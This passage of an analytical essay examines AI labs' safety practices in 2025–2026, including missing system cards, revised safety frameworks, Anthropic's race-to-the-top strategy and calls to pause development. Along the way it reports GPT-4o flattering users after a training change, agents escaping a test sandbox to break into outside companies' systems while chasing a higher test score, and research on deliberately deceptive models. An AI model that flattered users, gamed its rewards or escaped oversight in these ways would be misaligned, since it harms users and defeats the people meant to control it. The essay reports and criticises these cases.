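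Bankston thought the results might be missing because Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, or because it had finished them and was holding back the results until every user had the model. The second explanation now seems more likely. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of a "breach of trust" in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. Google DeepMind replied that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, check its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. In April the company had not said whether outside testers had checked the model. If the institute did test it before release, Google was less careless than its critics thought, and its silence caused much of the suspicion.

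OpenAI defended GPT-4.1 differently. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and so needed no system card, in a story excerpted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and the company published a report on two of them, o3 and o4-mini, two days after GPT-4.1 came out. If the company has tested a stronger model thoroughly and found it safe to release, a weaker one is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

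That argument works less well for everyday faults, such as a model that is easier to trick. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, which many businesses were using. The leader of one outside security team expected firms to switch and reuse their old safety instructions, which might not work on the new model, according to CyberScoop. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1, which had no system card of its own, to ChatGPT. The model had scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on a standard coding test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

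xAI offered no public defence at first. It did not respond when Fortune asked whether a system card for Grok 4 existed, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, said on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that even DeepSeek published such documents, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both men worked for competitors, and one of those competitors had just released GPT-4.1 without a report. Their point still holds, because nobody outside xAI could tell which tests Hendrycks meant.

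An afternoon of testing could have revealed some of Grok 4's faults. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a joke about an earlier version of Grok that had praised Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up Musk's opinions. xAI corrected both faults by changing the model's standing instructions, which the company published. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests and found the model "less aligned" than others it sells the same way.

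xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated six weeks after the release. On the same day, xAI (2025) dated the risk framework that the card relies on. For loss of control, the company's test for release was that the model should be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, so a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk anyway.

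Criticism did improve xAI's habits. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, describes tests the company ran before release. The law now also requires some of what companies used to promise voluntarily. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) was publishing a separate framework explaining how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

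The most disputed passage of OpenAI's revised framework allows the company to lower its safeguards against a dangerous ability if another developer releases a system with that ability and without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done first. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

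Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. They later quoted the sentence about comparable safeguards, but none of the conditions. Their summary makes the clause sound like permission to copy any rival. The clause applies only if the rival released its model without comparable safeguards, and it gives OpenAI only some freedom to adjust its own. Under the framework, OpenAI must also halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has worked out what safeguards such a model would need. Goldman and Kahn contrasted the new rules with an old ban on releasing anything above "medium" risk, but that ban applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the two policies are closer than they look.

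The critics were still right to notice the clause. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus thought OpenAI was admitting that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone". OpenAI can answer that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, its own strictness protects few people. Google could have defended releasing Bard after ChatGPT in the same way, though OpenAI's version adds a limit.

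Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, to use invented numbers, and OpenAI requires 8. If a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3, the limit would let OpenAI drop to 4 but not to 3. If every other company adopted the same clause, they could all drop to just above the careless company's level, but no lower. The clause would therefore stop companies from undercutting each other without end, but how low they could go would depend on the least careful developer. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether lowering its safeguards adds to the overall risk, even though OpenAI wants to make the release. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic adopted a comparable condition in February 2026.

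OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it would test for under the framework. Persuasion was the only category in which it had rated GPT-4o above "low". The company said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It said it would deal with manipulation through its rules for users and by watching for misuse. One safety researcher outside the company told Fortune that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake.

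### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing the framework, OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's review of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

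The fault came from further training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful, and the weight given to each signal shapes the model's character. For this update, OpenAI changed how the model used memory, recent data and user feedback, and added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

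An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone shows the model a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs ratings, because criticism is unwelcome, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intended that.

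OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. The automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test against the old version, and the small group of users who got the new one seemed to like it.

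The company also has experienced staff talk with each new model in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI weighed these concerns against good metrics and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

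The user test was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted those ratings too, along with preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well. Only the staff judged the model against a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which has a whole section against sycophancy, as Adler told Fortune (2025).

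OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched the early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The developer Simon Willison, who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared its longer review to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison (2025)).

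OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a rival in its review, so the episode is weaker evidence of haste than the testers' complaints in April. Another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same wrong result. The episode is better evidence of which warnings the company trusted. A firm that releases often will tend to prefer measures it can read quickly, but in this case only the slow, subjective check caught the problem.

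Two days of general use exposed the fault and OpenAI reversed it within the week, which supporters of iterative deployment can cite in its favour. But some staff had sensed a problem before anyone outside the company saw the model, and a rollback does not undo any decision a user made that weekend on the model's flattering advice. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, run a trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates. It concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch", less than three weeks after releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

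### OpenAI's code red

On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported. Two weeks earlier Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Google had declared its own code red three years before, in response to ChatGPT.

Altman postponed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and Pulse, a personal assistant that prepares a daily briefing. He wanted staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable, better adapted to each user and able to answer a wider range of questions. He encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving ChatGPT. By delaying advertising, OpenAI gave up some revenue to improve its main product.

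Google's earlier alarm had affected its safety process more, with quicker product reviews and talk of a lower bar on fairness. The reports on Altman's memo described no such change to OpenAI's reviews and identified no test that it had shortened or dropped, and the products it postponed were commercial. OpenAI had already adapted its framework to faster releases in April, so it had less reason than Google to change the rules in an emergency. Most coverage accurately described a race with Google, though a reader who remembered the disputes of the spring could easily take "code red" to mean a cut in safety.

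OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and its system card on 11 December. Some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer and business products, said that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for the release date. OpenAI did not disclose how much time its testers had, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure affected their work.

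Altman's plan for improving ChatGPT was a better reason for concern. The Journal reported that his memo called for better use of signals from users, the kind of feedback that had helped produce the flattering GPT-4o in April. He also wanted ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions, which may lead it to refuse fewer dangerous ones. Neither aim is reckless, and users had complained for years about needless refusals. But Altman was asking for a model that users would like more, after OpenAI had promised in May to hold back any model that behaved badly, even if users liked it.

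## Anthropic and caution as a selling point

In 2025 OpenAI and Google had to defend shorter tests and late safety reports. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with theirs, argues that caution can attract staff and customers, and that rivals will then become more cautious too. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

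Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to be OpenAI's vice president of research. In an early 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the council's president told him that a cynic would call the company's mission marketing. Amodei replied that he and his co-founders had left OpenAI because they felt its leaders were not taking the dangers seriously, and he gave examples of what Anthropic had given up for safety.

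### Why a cautious company builds frontier models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why people who fear AI might still build it. He argues that the size of the danger depends on how developers build and test AI. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, and he thinks stopping them all is infeasible. In his view, a careful company can develop safety methods, publish them and show that they do not ruin a business. If others follow, he argues, the total risk ends up lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

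Anthropic also believes that leading on safety requires work on the most capable models, not just theory and white papers, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was trying to build a version of Claude that deliberately deceived users, to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. An experiment like that on a weak model may reveal little about a strong one. Amodei also wants to work on the most capable models because he thinks the leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards.

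Amodei admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still influence others, though less. Both points weaken the case for being first. A company a few months behind could still do most of the safety research and have some of the influence. Leading is justified only if the extra influence outweighs the extra speed, and Amodei does not estimate either.

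### How a race to the top works

Anthropic uses "race to the top" to mean competition in which one company's safety practice pushes rivals to adopt it. Amodei explains it mainly through recruiting. He says many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for a particular responsible practice. He asks these new hires to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them this. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

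This changes the two-company game. In the original table, when only one company is careful, it gets 1 point and its hurried rival gets 4. Suppose staff and customers who prefer the careful company shift 2 points to it from the rival.

| | Rival tests for six months | Rival tests for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for six months | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Company tests for six weeks | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

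A careful company now gets 3 whatever its rival does, and a hurried one gets 2. This reward goes even to the first company to change, unlike blame that falls only on a company that hurries alone, and the rival then has a reason to follow. But the reward works only if more than 1 point moves and people can see the care they are rewarding. Candidates, for example, can read a published policy but cannot easily see an extra month of testing.

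Amodei's account is the main evidence that this happens in recruiting, and he has an interest in people believing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but doubts some of what candidates say. Applicants to Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise its cautious practices even if those practices did not matter to them. A rival that hears this praise then overestimates how much the practices matter for recruiting. If it adopted them for that reason, it might drop them when they became expensive.

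Customers sometimes reward companies for being less cautious. To prevent anyone from using its models to make a weapon, Anthropic blocks biology questions so strictly that it also blocks many harmless ones. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that competitors "sometimes sell against us" by advertising looser rules, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### The spread of safety frameworks

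Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, is a better test than the recruiting stories. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for handling germs. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. The company hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards and eventually law.

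Amodei overstated how quickly other companies followed Anthropic's policy when he told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that they "all followed suit" within a few months. Anthropic (2026) later named only OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having adopted broadly similar frameworks that quickly. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. The framework xAI used for Grok 4 dates from August 2025, almost two years after Anthropic's.

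The timing fits Anthropic's theory, but governments were also pushing companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before its summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. OpenAI could have answered the British request with general principles, so its choice of a similar design, with thresholds that trigger safeguards, suggests copying. Anthropic probably influenced the form of these policies more than companies' decisions to adopt them.

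The policies have since influenced laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, describes company frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. This may be the most lasting success of the race to the top, because laws also bind companies that would not adopt such policies to attract job candidates.

Having a framework does not make a company careful, as xAI's lax limit on dishonesty showed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's fall suggests that reputation does not push every company to improve.

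Companies also copy each other's looser rules. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits and fought the White House over them, at considerable risk to its business, but overall the companies loosened their restrictions. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival were careless, and ten months later Anthropic made its own promises depend on what rivals did.

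### The first Claude

Amodei's favourite example of a costly choice is the delay of the first Claude in 2022. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held the model back for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was and did not want to "kick off a race". He said Anthropic could arguably have made the impression that ChatGPT made, and that the delay had real commercial consequences but set the company's culture.

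When Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, it limited access to users it had approved. The general public got Claude 2 that July. Anthropic had worried that a release would set off a race, but this was no longer a reason to wait once ChatGPT came out and started one. The delay after that must have had other causes, such as safety work or an unfinished product.

The delay postponed the race by a few months at most. It is still good evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic was a small company with no large business to protect and much to gain from being first. But the delay had little effect on rivals. Google, for example, declared its code red within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. A company that waits in silence cannot start a race to the top, because job candidates and customers do not know that it waited.

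### Claude Mythos Preview

The next large delay was public from the start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, but kept it from general release. The model could find hidden flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic argued that the software industry needed time to prepare before such abilities became common. The developer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

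Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to search their own code for flaws. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The protection depends on how many of those flaws the partners repaired, which is fewer than they found.

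Anthropic had said that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everybody, but hoped to eventually offer models of that class safely. It released one to the public, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, according to mythos.one, a website about Mythos. Fable 5 redirects risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5, the version that does not redirect these requests.

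In his October reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational" and that waiting had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Ordinary testing would have taken part of the spring anyway, so the nine weeks between the announcement and the general release better measure the sacrifice than the full four months.

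Anthropic also benefited from the delay, because large companies tried the model early and the news that it was too dangerous to sell was excellent publicity for its abilities. But Anthropic could have had the publicity without losing nine weeks of sales, and Amodei is probably right that an immediate release would have earned more. Of the three cases, Mythos is the strongest in Anthropic's favor, since the company named a specific danger, used the time to reduce it, and released the model after adding safeguards.

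The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's own researchers could keep working with its best models, and by September Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Delaying a release therefore does much less to slow AI development than delaying training would.

### The promise to pause

Six weeks before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise. Its original policy required it, regardless of what its rivals did, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

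Anthropic had been adjusting the policy for some time. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, and it doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first had to apply its third safety level, it stopped requiring that level to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had a reason for each change. For example, it thought attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing it. Still, a policy constrains a company less if the company can rewrite the rules when they begin to apply.

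Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial it had supported were still unclear, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish.

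The other two reasons were that governments had moved slowly and now favoured economic growth, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

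The policy itself adds an argument about competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It now separates what it plans to do whatever others do, such as keeping its existing protections against biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in some circumstances:

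| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | to delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models can make that strong argument | to match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
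| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. None of the promises to delay covers the most worrying case, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic has no long lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards, so it may continue.

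In game-theory terms, Anthropic used to promise to be careful whatever its rivals did. Now it promises to be careful when its rivals are, or when it is far ahead. Under the new promise, all the companies could still hurry because each expects the others to.

The revision adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some cases. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. These measures make the company easier to criticise but do not force it to stop.

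Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member wrote that the new approach would avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's headline presented the change as a choice of speed, and PC Gamer's presented it as a broken promise. Anthropic's own announcement described a more realistic and transparent policy, without using the word "pause". Anthropic's reasons are serious, particularly the difficulty of knowing when a model has crossed a threshold. But competitive pressure led it to withdraw a promise that was supposed to hold under such pressure.

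### Warnings as advertising

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic warns about AI to sell it. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and had asked for transparency rules that would apply to Anthropic too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*.

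That October David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, attacked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and accused the company of "regulatory capture" (shaping rules to suit itself) through "fear-mongering". Clark called the accusation "perplexing". The dispute was partly about SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back openly. Amodei pointed out that the law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups.

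Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Later evidence supports him. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger, still at the company, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Coxon had given up his job and was accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, so he was unlikely to be promoting the company.

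A company can profit from a warning about AI even if the warning is sincere. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the two companies used the attention after Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious leaders, just when they needed money from the stock market. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the talk of extinction drew attention away from dangers that already exist, such as AI in weapons. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly criticized Anthropic's safety policy, which she thought had always neglected present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. She said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle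 amid growing competition in sector*.

The charge of marketing also overlooks that Anthropic's strategy, a race to the top on safety, requires marketing. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he wants to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", and companies cannot compete on a quality they do not advertise. The test is whether the advertised practices are real and expensive. Mythos meets that test, and the promise to pause met it until February 2026.

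### Speeding up the race

The charge that Anthropic accelerates the race it warns about is harder to answer, because Amodei partly accepts it. Mowshowitz says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in order to race to the top as well, and that this leads others to join both races. He thinks the strategy is a bad one because he finds Anthropic's idea of "the top" woefully inadequate. The strategy might be justified if good engineering and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe, but otherwise even careful rivals will build something dangerous, and will do so sooner.

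In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology more safely than others would. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed evidence that Anthropic was doing the opposite. According to Mowshowitz, the list included deals for $500 billion in computing power, an in-house chip design team, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weaker February policy. It also included the company's comment, after a White House agreement on superintelligence, that "you can't do safety from second place".

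In a long reply, Amodei called the chips and the computing deals ordinary business and defended the new policy as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better, including the comment about second place. He then gave his own list of costly decisions, including the Mythos delay, the strict biology filters, the support for SB 53 and the refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. He argued that together these far outweighed Calvin's examples.

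Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had been expensive and did not think any of them was a scheme, though he suspected that other considerations had forced several of them. He concluded that a company can be the best of those available and still not be good enough. Amodei listed what Anthropic had given up, while Calvin mostly listed what it had done to make AI advance faster. Neither list settled the argument, because a company can lose a great deal of money on safety and still speed up the field.

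### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The nonprofit had also published the one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in 2023. The signers said that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself beyond human control "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using its safety reputation to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

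At least 80 prominent people signed the petition at first (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026), and more than 1,000 had signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The signatories included Nobel laureates and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The leaders of the campaign group PauseAI signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. These people could not have agreed on how quickly a company should release a model, but they could all accuse Anthropic of not doing what it says.

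Some signers had other interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had advised xAI when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. The organisers acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were also racing, but singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to its own promises, but it could easily mislead people choosing between companies into thinking the others were safer.

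The accusations vary in strength. Amodei's essays support the first, since he warns of self-improving AI but thinks his strategy works best if Anthropic is ahead. Max Tegmark told The National that Anthropic was boasting to investors about self-improvement as a "competitive advantage", and the company's stock market filing did describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next. But Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. Anthropic published the February policy with a long explanation, not "quietly" as critics claim, although the omission of the word "pause" gives them some excuse.

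The evidence on the lobbying accusation is mixed. The center alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills in California and New York, according to Mint. Amodei had already written in October that the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. But Anthropic had given Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz, who studied the leaked text, doubted that it was better than no bill at all.

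Anthropic did not immediately comment on the statement. Amodei had conceded in October that the company could have handled the draft bill better. In his November essay, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. He also proposed that companies remain liable for harm even when they comply with the law. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points.

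## The incidents of 2026 and the calls to slow down

Amodei's autumn essays followed a summer in which AI systems had broken into real companies' computers. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause on models that did not exist yet, but by 2026 people who wanted a slower pace could point to what existing models had done. Many of these people ran or worked for the companies that had built those models.

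### An option to pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

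Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic wanted governments and developers to be able to "slow or temporarily pause" dangerous work. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* described this as a call for the major labs to consider a coordinated pause. But Anthropic had asked for the means to pause later, a smaller request.

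On 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would test the most capable models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become binding, according to *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026). Business Standard reported that the body could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

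### The July incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had left a closed test environment and reached the internet. They had entered the systems of at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products to measure their full capabilities.

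Days later Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had got into the live systems of three organisations during its own tests. A configuration error had given them internet access, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

The earlier disputes over GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were about how long to test a model before release. In July the harm happened during testing, so a later release date would not have prevented it. A company that wants to avoid such incidents has to test more securely or develop dangerous abilities more slowly. This is largely why the argument moved from the pace of releases to the pace of development.

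### The employees' petition

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

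Of the first 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. 267 signed anonymously. The total had reached 1,324 by the beginning of August, according to Willison. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, contrasted this with the 2023 letter, which it said outsiders had started and no core staff of the leading labs had signed. That is roughly right, although some DeepMind researchers did sign it.

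ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story on the Los Angeles station's site, would have given many readers a stronger impression of the request than the text of the request supports. The signers wanted someone to develop a way to slow AI progress, but they did not say when it should be used. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explained that they were not asking for a pause or for slower development of today's models.

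Some signers wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Schulman's comment points to a weakness in the petition. The signers asked the government to act, so their employers did not have to give up anything. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed it. The petition did not meet the standard for a costly signal in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that Helen Toner co-wrote. It still mattered because senior scientists at rival companies had now said publicly that they would accept a shared limit. Each company needs to know this about the others before it can risk slowing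 down.

Huxiu reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected the same day, although his own chief scientist had signed. He argued that preaching doom and centralising control was itself more dangerous. According to Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, the signers must have known that petitioning this particular government was futile.

### From OpenAI's first pause to Coxon's resignation

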